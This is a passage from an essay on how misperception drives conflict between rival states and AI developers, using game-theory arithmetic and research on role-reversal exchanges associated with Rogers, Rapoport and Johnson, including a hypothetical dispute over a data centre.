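# Role reversal and other structured exchanges for reducing misperception between rival states and AI developers

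## What do rivals misperceive, and how does that lead to conflict?

In international relations, a misperception is a false belief about what a rival wants, can do, has done or believes. Governments have armed, issued threats and gone to war because of such beliefs. From the Cold War onwards, psychologists and diplomats tried to correct them through structured exchanges such as role reversal, in which each party states the other's position until the other accepts the statement as accurate. The same errors can arise between the United States and China as they compete over artificial intelligence (AI), and between the companies that build it.

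### Kinds of error

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *War and Misperception* (1988), used "misperception" broadly to cover inaccurate inferences, miscalculated consequences and wrong guesses about how others will react to a policy. Rivals can misread each other's intentions. In the 1930s, advocates of appeasement misread Hitler's aims, while Hitler doubted as late as the summer of 1939 that Britain would fight. Governments also misjudge capabilities. Every participant in the First World War expected it to be short, and the British overestimated how vulnerable the German economy was when they entered the Second.

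The two kinds of error can combine. A government has a motive to attack at once if it expects to win a war today but sees little hope in diplomacy and expects its military position to worsen. Jervis suspected that pessimism about the future may even produce the confidence in winning, because leaders who face an intolerable future want to believe there is a way out. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, adds that governments can also misjudge third states. In both world wars, the combatants misjudged what neutral states would do.

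The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, use a different classification. They define mistrust as uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities. Misperception, which they use more narrowly than usual, is the imperfect observation of an adversary's actions. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the adversary has perceived in the past, or about how far it trusts you now. For example, Sparta mistrusted Athens if it was unsure whether Athenian leaders wanted to dominate the Peloponnese. It misperceived Athens if it took a junior Athenian commander's rash act for Athenian policy. The two cities misunderstood each other if Athens considered its naval build-up routine and assumed that Sparta did too, while Sparta saw it as aggression.

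Misunderstanding is the least familiar of these, but examples are easy to find. In 1973 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Nixon that the situation in the Middle East was unacceptable. Jervis thinks Soviet leaders may well have believed this statement honoured an agreement to consult Washington about threats to peace. The Americans took it as a threat, and when war broke out that autumn they complained that Moscow had given no warning.

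At a security conference in 2022, for example, the American defence secretary said that US policy on Taiwan had not changed but that China's apparently had. The Chinese defence minister blamed the change on Taiwanese separatists and outside forces. When the minister vowed to fight if Taiwan seceded, the American side took it as an escalation, but according to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, the Chinese side thought he was only repeating a standing position.

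### The security dilemma as a game

Two states can drift into conflict even if both would rather avoid it. The usual explanation is the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines this as the problem that much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. Britain before 1914 needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid a coast or cut off a colony. British ministers saw this problem in the German fleet. Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but German colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the British fleet, whatever London intended.

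The logic can be stated exactly as a small game in which two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to restrain themselves or race, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each side ranks mutual restraint first, racing alone second, a race between both third, and restraint while its rival races last. Jervis takes this ranking from Rousseau's stag hunt, in which the hunters will all eat venison if they stay at their posts, but any one of them can chase a rabbit and leave the rest with nothing.

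Let p be the chance that the other side restrains. Restraint yields 4 if the other side restrains and 0 if it races, for an average of 4p. Racing yields 3 if the other side restrains and 2 if it races, for an average of 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint does at least as well as racing only if 4p is at least p + 2, which requires p to be at least two thirds. A government that puts p at 60 per cent expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though the outcome it most wants is for both sides to restrain.

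Acemoglu and Wolitzky include fear in their version by supposing that each side is either "normal", with preferences like those in the table, or "bad", in which case it races whatever happens. With the payoffs above, two normal players can settle on restraint only if neither thinks the other has more than a one-in-three chance of being bad. Suppose everyone knows that A is normal, but A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is bad. A races to protect itself. B knows what A believes, so it expects A to race and races too, even though it is certain that A is normal. To avoid this, A would need evidence that B is normal, and B would need to know that A had accepted it. Even if both are certain that the other is normal, they may still race, because if each expects the other to race, for whatever reason, racing brings 2 and restraint brings 0.

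The harm a state would suffer from being exploited matters as well as trust. Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited, which scores 0 in the table, drives the dilemma most strongly. If being exploited scored 1 instead, restraint would earn 3p + 1, and an even chance of restraint by the other side would be enough. Britain was in roughly this position after the Napoleonic Wars. It was an island with stable politics, so it could wait until a troublemaker on the Continent had made his intentions clear. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and could not wait, and its chancellor Metternich claimed a right to interfere in other states' affairs.

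A planner can also overlook the best outcome. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson, writing for the British army, compared what would happen if Britain alone built a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, if Russia alone built one, and if both did. He concluded that Britain should build, but his memorandum left out the case in which neither country did.

So far the two sides have moved at the same time. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also let one side move first while the other watches, which means the second side can misread the first side's move. Suppose a normal rival copies the move it sees. If it always sees correctly, peace becomes easier. The first mover gets 2 from racing, and 4 from restraint if its rival is normal, so it needs only an even chance that the rival is normal to choose restraint. But the rival may mistake restraint for racing. If the chance of that mistake is m and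 the chance that the rival is normal is q, restraint earns 4q(1 − m) on average, against a sure 2 from racing. If the rival errs one time in ten, q must be about 56 per cent for restraint to match racing. If it errs one time in four, q must be two thirds, and taking turns no longer makes peace easier than moving at the same time. If it errs half the time, the first mover must be certain that its rival is normal.

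When rivals play repeatedly, the outcome depends heavily on whether both sides learn of each misreading. If they do, two normal players eventually recognise each other as normal and settle into restraint. If misreadings stay private, the side that held back does not know that its rival saw a hostile act, so it cannot tell retaliation for an imagined provocation from unprovoked aggression. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that conflict can then become permanent.

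This result depends on the payoffs. If racing alone brought 5 instead of 3, racing would earn 3p + 2, which is more than 4p however large p is, and each side would race even if it were certain of the other's restraint. That game is the prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance about the rival's plans is useless in a single round of it, though Jervis notes that indefinite repetition makes cooperation possible again. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of the problem, and that a security dilemma need not have the implications that others ascribe to it. The objection is a fair warning against basing policy on a payoff table alone. The stag hunt describes rivals who prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, and the arithmetic can't establish that a particular pair of rivals has that preference.

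### Two models, opposite advice

Jervis set out two models of how misperception leads to war. In the spiral model, two states could bridge their differences but exaggerate each other's hostility. Each relies on threats rather than conciliation to keep the peace, and each threat confirms the other's fears. In the deterrence model, one state really is aggressive and underestimates how hard the others will fight to preserve the existing order. The others may encourage this mistake by offering compromises that the aggressor takes for weakness. Jervis associated the spiral model with the outbreak of the First World War in 1914 and the deterrence model with the lead-up to the Second in the 1930s, but warned that neither war fits its model closely.

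MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"* explains how false beliefs lead to conflict in each model. A spiral requires one false belief, that punishment will improve the other side's behaviour. When the behaviour gets worse, the punishing side concludes that the punishment was too mild and punishes harder. The deterrence model requires two false beliefs. One side makes concessions, wrongly expecting better behaviour in return. The other side then wrongly dismisses the appeaser's later threats, goes too far and sets off a war.

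Aggressive and frightened states therefore call for opposite responses. A show of force would stop an aggressor but convince a frightened state that it was right to be afraid, while a concession would calm a frightened state but teach an aggressor to ask for more. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) applies this choice to current American policy towards China and Russia. If they are greedy, the standard prescription is to deter them by strengthening military advantages and communicating resolve, but if they are insecure, policymakers face a security dilemma and the answer is much less simple.

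Which model applies depends on facts about the rival. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout distinguishes between whether the other state is an aggressor and whether it sees itself as one. Threats are safest against a state that knows it has large hidden aims, because it is probing to find out whether anyone has noticed. Some aggressors forget each act of aggression as soon as they have committed it and may react to firmness much as an innocent state would. The choice of model also depends on whether the rival believes its claims are legitimate, how strong it is, and whether getting what it demands would make it stronger.

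Jervis concluded that people who argue for one model over the other mostly disagree about a particular state's intentions. One could simply ask the state what it intends. Jervis remarks that this would sound hopelessly naive coming from an academic, yet the United States asked Stalin soon after the Second World War, and British officials often discussed asking Hitler. He also cites a historian who judged that the most anti-Russian member of Disraeli's cabinet in the 1870s would have calmed down if he had read the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. But if the tsar had expected British ministers to read his telegrams, he could have written them to deceive. Words are weak evidence when a hostile party could say them just as easily, so theorists look for costly signals, which are acts that a hostile party would be less willing to perform.

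Since the uncertainty may never go away, Jervis advised states to choose policies that would not fail disastrously if they had misread the rival. That means combining firmness with reassurance. He admitted that neither officials nor scholars had fully worked out how to do it.

### Conflicts that rest on real differences

States can go to war even when they see each other accurately. A state may rationally fight a war it thinks it will probably lose if giving in would be almost as bad as defeat. Japan overrated its chances in 1941 because it wrongly expected the United States to accept a limited war, but Jervis doubts that this error was decisive. Japan preferred the risk of defeat to giving up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred war to letting Japan keep it. Jervis thinks the threats and countermeasures the two traded through the 1930s mostly revealed an existing conflict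 of aims, although they looked like a textbook spiral. Even if a role reversal had led each government to state the other's position accurately, the positions would still have been incompatible.

Accurate perception can even make things worse. Jervis points out that if Hitler had understood his adversaries better, he might have found a way to fight them on more favourable terms. Van Evera, in *What Were They Thinking?*, adds that a state unaware of its own insecurity may refrain from a war it would otherwise start, though he thinks misperception raises the risk of war more often than it lowers it. Jervis believes that the leaders of 1914 would have held back had they foreseen four years of slaughter, so in that sense misperception caused the First World War. But their fatal mistake was about what the war would be like, and he suspects that their misreadings of one another's intentions that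 July were not crucial.

Some spirals happen without any error. A state may arm knowing that it is threatening its neighbour, because it sees no other way to be safe, and the neighbour then responds as expected. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera calls this tragedy and contrasts it with two kinds of blunder. The first comes from a general belief that threats make others comply, and the second from ignorance of what the rival cares about. For example, when American forces advanced towards the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China, in 1950, Washington failed to grasp that China saw a vital interest in keeping them away. An exchange between rivals can help most with the second kind of blunder, because the rival is the best available source on its own concerns. It can do little about a tragic spiral unless the parties also find a way to be safe without threatening anyone.

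Scholars disagree about how many conflicts are avoidable in this sense. Using a one-round model, the political scientist Andrew Kydd concluded that spirals between states that only want security are probably a small share of observed conflicts, and a smaller one as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky dispute this. In their repeated game, such conflicts remain fairly likely even when misreadings are very rare, because one private mistake can do lasting damage. Historical evidence does not resolve this, because scholars often cannot establish what a government intended even when all its records are open, and they have studied wars far more than peaceful relationships. Jervis suspected that when states get along, it is more often because routine and constraint govern their dealings than because they see each other correctly.

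### The mirror image

Jervis thought states overestimate others' hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders know their own intentions are peaceful and assume everybody else knows it too. In 1950 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, saw no danger that China would enter the Korean War to defend itself, because he assumed the Chinese understood that America was no threat to them. When China did enter, American leaders could explain it only as the result of unremitting hatred of the United States.

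The same assumption lies behind an argument Richard Perle made when describing the views of Senator Henry Jackson, his employer at the time. The argument was that if the United States was unsure about Soviet intentions, it should build up its arms, because it would need them if the Soviets were aggressive and would only have wasted money if they were not. This leaves out the possibility that the build-up frightens a peaceful rival into arming.

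Rivals also pay more attention to threatening events, such as a crisis or a new weapon, which make news, than to signs of restraint such as a withdrawal. For example, the withdrawal of Soviet troops from Finland after the Second World War made little impression on Washington.

The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner could talk to Soviet citizens in their own language. He was born in Moscow, and he recalled in an interview that his parents kept speaking Russian at home after he came to the United States just before his sixth birthday (Elder, 1998, *SRCD Oral History Interview*). *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026) quotes and summarises his 1961 article, in which he reported that the Russians' distorted picture of America was "curiously similar to our view of them". He called this a mirror image. Each side interpreted the other's actions as hostile and aggressive, and Bronfenbrenner warned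 that such beliefs could bring about the conduct they predicted.

He found the habit in children as well. Residua's *Young Trees* (1983) reprints his account of an American classroom in which a pupil asked why the Russians had trees along a road. One child suggested that the trees blocked the view of what lay beyond, and another that planting them made work for prisoners. When asked why American roads had trees, the children said they were for shade and to keep the dust down.

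These are the impressions of one well-placed observer, who measured nothing. Matching descriptions are also weaker evidence of error than they seem, because two states that really did mean each other harm would describe each other in the same terms and both be right. The children's answers about the trees do show a double standard, since they gave an innocent explanation for the trees at home and a sinister one for the trees abroad. Abbe, writing for the US Army War College, finds the same pattern between the United States and China, each of which describes the other as expansionist, escalatory and revisionist. The match is imperfect here, because Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, though American views may be moving towards the Chinese level of suspicion.

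### Why AI is hard to read from outside

AI makes most of these judgments harder because it is a general-purpose technology. A model that helps programmers repair software can also help an attacker find flaws in it, and an army can use a data centre built for paying customers. States and developers can therefore infer little about what a rival wants from what it has built. The same was true of the British fleet, which could block German trade as well as protect Britain's own.

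Much AI development is also secret. Companies guard their training methods and may use their strongest models internally before outsiders know about them, and governments classify military uses. A satellite photograph can show a data centre but not what its machines are computing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky speculate that one side misreads another's actions more often when those actions are hard to observe, as in covert and cyber operations. AI development is also hard to observe. In the game, secrecy raises m, the chance that one side mistakes the other's restraint for racing.

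AI changes quickly, so an estimate of a rival's capabilities can be right when an analyst writes it and wrong a few months later. Developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, so a rival that answers questions about its plans in good faith may still give the wrong answer. Speed may also make holding back alone more harmful, if a short lead can grow into a lasting one. If the side that restrains alone ends up with −2 instead of 0, the expected payoff from restraint is 6p − 2, where p is the chance that the other side also restrains, and p has to reach 80 per cent before restraint is worth the risk.

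## How does a role-reversal exchange work?

In a role-reversal exchange, each side states the other's position and concerns as it understands them, and the other side corrects the statement until it can accept it as accurate. Neither side has to agree with the position it states. Without such an exchange, a government can misjudge a rival's concerns for years, because the people who could correct its guess never see it.

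### Rogers's rule

The American psychotherapist Carl Rogers gave the procedure its modern form. He spoke about failures of communication at a 1951 conference at Northwestern University, according to The Marginalian's *How to Fix Breakdowns in Communication* (2025), and the Harvard Business Review published his argument in 1952. The magazine reprinted it in 1991 in *Barriers and Gateways to Communication*, alongside a piece by Harvard Business School professor F. J. Roethlisberger.

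Rogers believed the main obstacle to communication is the habit of evaluating what other people say. If someone remarks that the Democrats are showing good sense, most listeners immediately agree or disagree, or decide the speaker is a liberal. The stronger the feelings, the more likely both people are to judge instead of listen. Rogers suggested a rule to try in the next argument with a spouse or friend. Before speaking, each person must restate the previous speaker's ideas and feelings "accurately and to that speaker's satisfaction".

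Under the rule, the speaker judges whether the listener has understood. Rogers warned that following it is one of the most difficult things a person can attempt, and that people who manage it have to revise drastically what they were about to say. He expected the emotion to fade and the remaining differences to become rational and understandable. He imagined labour and management each stating the other's case in terms the other accepted, without conceding anything. He thought a reasonable solution would almost surely follow, but offered no evidence for this.

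Roethlisberger's half of the article shows what happens without such a rule. A boss called Smith tells an employee called Bill the best way to do his job, and Bill replies, "Oh yeah?" Smith assumes Bill has not understood, so he explains again. When that fails, he starts to think Bill is uncooperative or stupid. Another boss, Jones, hears the same reply and asks Bill what he means. Governments behave like Smith when they answer a rival's objection by repeating their own policy.

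The rule is much older than Rogers. The negotiation expert William Ury traces it at least to the Middle Ages, when theologians at the University of Paris could reply to an opponent only after repeating the opponent's point to his satisfaction. Others had also thought of using it in negotiations, including Cohen, who proposed in 1950 and 1951 that negotiators reverse roles to better understand both their own positions and their opponents'.

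Rogers thought people seldom listen this way partly because most are afraid that if they really understand an opponent, they may come to see things the opponent's way. Listening is also hardest when emotions are strong, which is when it is most needed. Therapists had seen the method work only in small groups that met face to face, and Rogers admitted that he did not know what would work between large groups far apart or between people who speak for others. Diplomats speak for others, so his doubt applies to most exchanges between states.

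Rogers nevertheless sketched an international version. A neutral group would visit each of two countries in a dispute and summarise that country's views of the other, revising the summary until the country accepted it. The group would then distribute both summaries widely. He thought people could take in the feelings of those who hate them more easily from a neutral party than from an angry enemy. The group could also begin with a little cooperation from just one side. The drawback is that the group does all the restating, so neither country shows the other that it has understood.

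Three decades later, Rogers, in *A Psychologist Looks at Nuclear War*, applied the same ideas to the United States and the Soviet Union. He argued that in every feud each group is certain that it is right and good and that the other is wrong and bad, and that the hardest thing for either to accept is that the other feels equally certain. His evidence came from groups he had led, including one of five Protestants and four Catholics who spent sixteen hours together discussing the violence in Belfast. Rogers reported that old hatreds softened and in some cases changed deeply. A film of the meetings had to leave out some remarks because they showed so much understanding of the other side that they would have endangered the speakers at home.

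This is a facilitator's account of his own work, with no comparison group or measurements, and the participants had agreed to spend a weekend with their enemies. The missing remarks do illustrate a problem for representatives, who may return from an exchange with views their own side will not accept. Rogers complained that nobody had prepared for this at Camp David in 1978, where President Carter brought together Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel. He admired the way Carter listened to an angry meeting and then calmly summarised the issues each leader had raised. But Carter was a mediator, and Rogers conceded that he was far from neutral. Carter's summary could reassure Sadat that Carter had understood him, but not that Begin had.

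### Rapoport's three steps

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician by training, made Rogers's rule the first step of a longer procedure. *Tit for Tat and Beyond* describes him as a leading figure in systems science, the study of conflict and cooperation, and peace research. His book *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) classifies conflicts by what the parties are trying to do. In a fight, each party tries to harm the other out of fear or hatred. In a game, they try to outwit each other within shared rules, and in a debate, each tries to convince the other.

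Rapoport then asked how anyone convinces an opponent. Rewards and punishments can change a person's behaviour, but only if the persuader controls them, and rivals rarely have that much control over each other. Explaining a belief away as the product of hidden motives may work on a patient or a student who trusts the persuader, but it fails between enemies because both can do it. Rapoport observed that anti-Communists explained away Communists' beliefs in Freudian terms, while Communists explained away anti-Communists' beliefs in Marxist terms. Rogers's approach is based on the idea that people defend their beliefs when they feel threatened, so the persuader begins by removing the threat.

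The first step is to state the opponent's case in a form the opponent accepts. Rapoport called this the assurance of understanding, and it is meant to make the opponent more willing to listen. People who think they have not been heard keep repeating themselves. Rapoport believed that they would reconsider their own outlook only after listening to someone else, and that they would listen only to someone who had listened to them. The person restating the case also learns from this step, because the opponent corrects any mistakes.

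Next, each side identifies the other position's region of validity, meaning the conditions under which it would be right. Rapoport thought that almost any opinion has such a region. Even the claim that black is white is true of a photographic negative. Debaters ordinarily look for the cases in which their opponent is wrong, and this step has them do the opposite. It is meant to change how each side judges the other's position, and then its own. A government that has worked out when its rival's fears would be justified may notice that its own claims also hold only under certain conditions.

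In the last step, the assumption of similarity, each party looks in itself for the faults it sees in the other, such as rigidity or ruthlessness, and credits the other with some of the honesty and good sense it claims for itself. Rapoport wanted this step to change the picture of the opponent as a different and worse kind of person. Bronfenbrenner's American pupils, who thought that Russians planted roadside trees to hide something, saw Russians that way.

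This is also the riskiest step, because the assumption can be false. A peaceful government that assumes an aggressor is like itself will expect restraint and may not get it. Dean Acheson erred over Korea because he made a related assumption, that the Chinese saw American intentions as he did. Rapoport's order offers some protection, since by the third step the parties have corrected each other's statements and can check the assumption against them.

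Critics doubted that people could follow the procedure. *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961), a reply in *Management Science*, accepts the principles for conflicts between individuals wherever Rapoport's assumptions hold, but argues that they are hard to apply even in a friendly debate, citing how Rapoport himself had commented on a paper in the same issue.

Rapoport later narrowed his claims, writing that every method has a limited region of validity. Around 1960 he had hoped for a debate between liberalism and communism under these rules, because he believed the Cold War was largely a problem of communication. By 1968 he was campaigning against the Vietnam War and found the approach mostly irrelevant to that work, because he thought it impossible to communicate this way with a state that was waging war.

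### Why the other side must be able to object

Many readers know the procedure as "Rapoport's rules", a version that the philosopher Daniel Dennett published in 2013. In Dennett's version, the critic first restates the target's position so well that the target wishes he had put it that way. The critic then lists points of agreement, mentions anything he has learned from the target, and only after that objects. This is courteous in a review, but the target never has to restate the critic's position, and a critic writing alone can judge his own restatement without asking the target.

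"Role reversal" is also a technique in psychodrama, a form of therapy in which patients act out scenes from their lives. A patient may play a parent, for example, and answer as the parent would. This may tell the patient and the therapist a good deal, but the parent need not be in the room, so a patient's mistake about what the parent wants can go unnoticed. The same is true when an army assigns some of its own officers to play the enemy in a war game.

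People may also argue an opponent's side for reasons unrelated to understanding the opponent. In *Performance Evaluation as a Determinant of Willingness to Defend a Counterattitudinal Position*, Druckman and Rozelle (1975) asked 196 University of Houston students for their views on either the virgin birth or natural birth control, then told each to prepare to defend the opposite end of the scale in a debate. Students could choose a position closer to their own, but this might reduce their chances of winning.

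Half of the students agreed to argue the opposing side, and 35 per cent would not move from their own view. On average, students who expected to debate in private were willing to move 49 per cent of the way to the assigned position, compared with 63 per cent for those who expected an audience to rate their performance. Students who expected an audience were also more inclined to see the debate as a contest with a winner and a loser. The debate never took place, so the study measures only willingness, but it suggests that a delegate who argues the rival's case fluently in front of colleagues may mainly want to impress them.

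Perspective-taking, in which a person imagines the other's view, is even easier and needs no opponent. Separate experiments test whether it makes people more accurate or less hostile. In role reversal, accuracy does not depend on how well anyone imagines the other's view, because a clumsy first guess does little harm if the other side can object to it.

### A constructed example: the unannounced data centre

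In a hypothetical case, State A has built a very large data centre without announcing it. State B finds the building in satellite photographs, notices an air base nearby, and suspects that A will use the centre to train AI models for cyber attacks. Officials from the two states meet and agree to restate each other's positions before they argue.

B's delegate first says that A has secretly built a military site because it wants a decisive lead before B notices. A's delegate rejects the statement, which is B's suspicion phrased as A's view. According to A's delegate, a private company owns the centre and built it to train and run models for paying customers. A's government kept quiet because B had restricted chip exports to A the last time a company announced a project of this size. The defence ministry has not reserved any machines, though it rents computing power from other companies and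 might do so here.

B's delegate tries again, saying that A regards the centre as a commercial project, hid it because it feared losing its chip supply, and sees nothing wrong with the ministry renting part of it later. A's delegate asks for one addition, that A believes B exaggerates military risks to hold back A's industry. B's delegate includes it, and A accepts the statement.

A's delegate goes next and says that B wants to stay ahead in AI and treats any competitor as a threat. B's delegate replies that B has known about other large centres in A for years and never protested. B is worried because the company could switch the machines from commercial to military work within days, and nobody outside would see the change. After A's delegate tries again, the two agree on this wording: B can accept a large data centre in A as long as B would have warning of any change in the centre's purpose.

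The second and third steps go faster. B's delegate grants that secrecy made sense for a government that expected to lose its chips if it made an announcement. A's delegate grants that suspicion is reasonable for a government that can see only a roof and some power lines. Both then admit some similarities. B's armed forces also rent commercial computing power, and B has not announced all of its own centres, about which A's analysts had assumed the worst.

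B still does not know whether A's account is true, since the company could be a front and the ministry could already have signed a contract. A does not know whether B will use what it has heard to restrict chip exports again. They also disagree about whether a centre that rents some machines to an army counts as a military site, and more facts about this centre would not settle the question.

Still, B learned that its own export controls had encouraged the secrecy that alarmed it, which satellite photographs could not have shown. The two governments can now negotiate over whether A would give notice before a change of use and whether B would agree not to punish companies for announcing their projects.

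### What the experiments found

A and B seemed to want opposite things, but A could keep its centre and its chips while B got its warning. In other disputes, one side can get what it wants only if the other does not. David Johnson, a student of the conflict psychologist Morton Deutsch at Columbia University, suspected that role reversal would help in the first kind of dispute but might do harm in the second. Two rivals may get along partly because neither has noticed how much they disagree, and role reversal could remove such misunderstandings, which Johnson and Deutsch called benevolent.

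*Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries* (Deutsch, 1966) describes an experiment that Johnson published in 1967. Each of the eighty subjects, all male high school and college students, believed that he was on a team of four preparing one side of a civil lawsuit. In fact, one of his teammates was the experimenter's assistant and the other two were voices on a tape. At the end of the preparation, the team elected him as its negotiator.

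He then met a negotiator from the other side. Each man presented his team's position for five minutes. In the role-reversal condition, each then spent five minutes presenting the other's position, and the pair negotiated for half an hour while continuing to reverse roles. In the comparison condition, each used the second five minutes for a rebuttal, and the pair then negotiated freely.

Johnson told every subject that the two positions were incompatible, but this was true for only half of them. In the incompatible disputes the positions were opposite ends of a single scale, so both could not be right. In the others they concerned two different scales, and both could be right at once. The experimenter also rated how involved and how sincere each man was, and how adequately he performed. Deutsch gives the direction of the results but no averages:

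| Measure | Role reversal compared with rebuttal |
|---|---|
| Knowing the opponent's position | Better |
| Knowing one's own position | No better |
| Feeling that the opponent understood | Better if the positions were compatible, worse if they were not |
| Privately changing one's attitude; seeing the two positions as similar; seeing the opponent as a similar person | More if the positions were compatible, less if they were not, but only among men with high ratings for involvement or adequacy |
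| Reaching agreement; willingness to compromise; changing position in the negotiation; opinion of the negotiation, the opponent and oneself; similarity of basic beliefs | The predicted pattern did not appear |

Role reversal therefore taught people the other side's position, as its advocates most expected, but it did not reliably produce agreements. Whether a negotiator changed his position in public depended on whether the positions were compatible, and the discussion method made no difference. Men who were good at role reversal were more likely to reach agreement, but this is only a correlation, and they might have negotiated well by any method.

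The strangest result is that, in incompatible disputes, men who had reversed roles understood their opponents better than men who had argued normally, yet felt less well understood. Perhaps people take continued disagreement as a sign that the other person has missed the point. Or it may be more discouraging to hear an opponent state one's case well and then reject it than to hear him get it wrong. Deutsch's report does not test either explanation.

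Men who were highly involved in role reversal felt better understood when the positions were compatible but less understood when the positions were incompatible. Deutsch does not report whether sincerity had a separate effect, although the experimenter rated it, so the study does not show how much harm an insincere restatement does. Rogers and Rapoport both thought that sincerity was essential.

These findings have several limitations. The subjects negotiated in pairs, so each combination of method and type of dispute had only about ten negotiations, which is very few for detecting a difference in how often people agree. Three of the effects appeared only among men whom the experimenter had rated highly. Johnson assigned subjects to a discussion method but could not control how skilled they were at it, and skilled role reversers may differ from skilled debaters in other ways. The negotiators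 were also defending a position they had received less than an hour earlier.

The procedure in Johnson's experiment was also weaker than Rogers's rule. Deutsch describes a fixed five minutes of role reversal and does not say that the opponent had to accept the statement. Subjects may have corrected each other in the half hour that followed, but nothing required them to. A negotiator whose opponent must keep trying until he is satisfied might be less likely to leave feeling misunderstood, but the experiment cannot show whether this is so.

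Muney and Deutsch (1968), in *The effects of role-reversal during the discussion of opposing viewpoints*, defined role reversal as a discussion in which each of two people presents the other's viewpoint. They reported that theorists thought it might reduce conflict by making people less defensive, improving their understanding, making opponents seem more alike, and drawing attention to the merits of the other view and the weak points of one's own. Druckman and Rozelle cite the study as evidence that the nature of the issue influences compromise and attitude change in such debates, which fits Johnson's finding that the effects of role reversal depend on the dispute.

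Johnson continued to study the technique and reviewed the research in 1971. He now defined role reversal as presenting another person's viewpoint and feelings accurately, warmly and authentically, and he accepted that only one of the two people might do it. He wrote that practitioners had reported promising results, but that nobody had studied the method systematically until recently.

Later reviewers were less favorable. Weiss-Wik, who surveyed the research on negotiation in 1983, concluded that the results were a reason to avoid the procedure, or at least to use it cautiously. He thought it might work best on illusory conflicts, in which the parties only believe that they disagree, but noted that once they discovered this, they would have nothing left to negotiate. This somewhat understates the method's value. In Johnson's compatible disputes, both sides began by believing that they were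 opposed, and finding out otherwise is a large gain if the alternative is an arms race. But two governments can't know beforehand which kind of dispute they have. They may learn it only from the exchange, which is a reason to hold the first one in private.

Research on role reversal then declined. In *Role Reversal in Psychodrama*, Kellerman lists uses of the technique in clinics, schools and industry, but the studies of attitude change he cites all date from 1967 to 1971. He also mentions an early paper that ended with twenty-six hypotheses about how role reversal works, most of which remain untested. The case for using it between states thus depends on a few experiments with students and the reports of practitioners who believed in it.

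### Understanding without goodwill

The negotiators in these experiments had little reason to lie about their own positions, but rival states often have reason to. When A accepts B's statement of A's position, B learns that it has correctly understood what A says, but not whether A means it. A does not learn whether B is friendly, because an accurate account of a rival's fears is just as useful to a hostile government.

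An accepted statement may prove little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that B thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the data centre is civilian. If it is civilian, A would give the account it gave 95 per cent of the time. If it is military, A would want B to believe the same account and would give it 80 per cent of the time. After hearing the account, B should raise its estimate that the centre is civilian to 0.57 ÷ (0.57 + 0.32), or about 64 per cent. In the stag-hunt game described earlier, a state needed to be at least two thirds sure of the other's restraint before restraining itself. If B treats a civilian centre as restraint, it would still race, because 64 per cent is below that threshold.

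The answer changes if A says or offers something that would be risky for a government with a military site. For example, A might name the company's customers, knowing that B can check with some of them. If a government hiding a military programme would do this only 40 per cent of the time, B's estimate rises to 0.57 ÷ (0.57 + 0.16), or about 78 per cent, and restraint becomes the better choice. Role reversal can help A find out what evidence B is looking for, but A still has to provide it.

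John Gabarro, also of Harvard Business School, made a similar criticism in a commentary printed with Rogers and Roethlisberger. He thought they had assumed that understanding a conflict amounts to resolving it. Research on labour relations and international negotiation suggested to him that understanding improves the bargaining but cannot end a conflict by itself. He added that people speak candidly only to someone they already have some trust in, and that a large difference in power makes candour harder. An employee who expects to be fired for a frank answer will not give one, however well his boss listens. A's delegate took a comparable risk in explaining why A had kept the data centre secret.

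The procedure can correct errors about what the other side has perceived, even between rivals who don't trust each other. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated game, misreadings that stayed private did the most lasting damage. A first restatement brings such a misreading into the open. When B described the data centre as a bid for a decisive lead, A learned what B thought it had seen. A could then respond to that belief, whether or not B believed the reply.

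## Does taking a rival's perspective make people more accurate or less hostile?

The delegates from A and B could correct each other because they were in the same room. A government usually has to work out a rival's view alone, and the standard advice is perspective-taking, or imagining the rival's view. Its advocates expect it to make people understand the rival better and be less hostile.

Understanding a rival more accurately doesn't necessarily make people less hostile. Suppose a state in the stag-hunt game needs to be at least two thirds sure of its rival's restraint to hold back itself. It starts out 70 per cent sure, then considers the rival's perspective and correctly lowers its estimate to 60 per cent, so it races. People can also warm to a rival while remaining wrong about what the rival wants. Most of the experiments below measured either accuracy or hostility, so a good result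 on one is not evidence about the other.

### Guessing what other people fear

To measure accuracy, a researcher needs to know the right answer, and in relations between states that answer is often disputed even decades later. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, avoided the problem by having Americans guess what worried other Americans.

The 839 participants each received one issue at random, either climate change or illegal immigration, and rated how dangerous it was from 0 to 100. Half then described their own concerns by rating how relevant nine kinds of harm were to them, including bodily injury, financial loss and a loss of status for their group, and how strongly they felt ten emotions. The other half answered the same questions as they thought people worried about the issue would.

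The right answers came from people in the first half who had rated the danger at 50 or more. These people disagreed about what worried them, so an average would have described few of them. Landau-Wells instead compressed the nine ratings into three combinations that kept at least 75 per cent of the variation, and plotted each worried person as a point in three dimensions. She then drew a boundary around the cloud of points and counted any guess inside it as accurate. She also simulated 500 sets of random answers to see how well someone could do by guessing at random.

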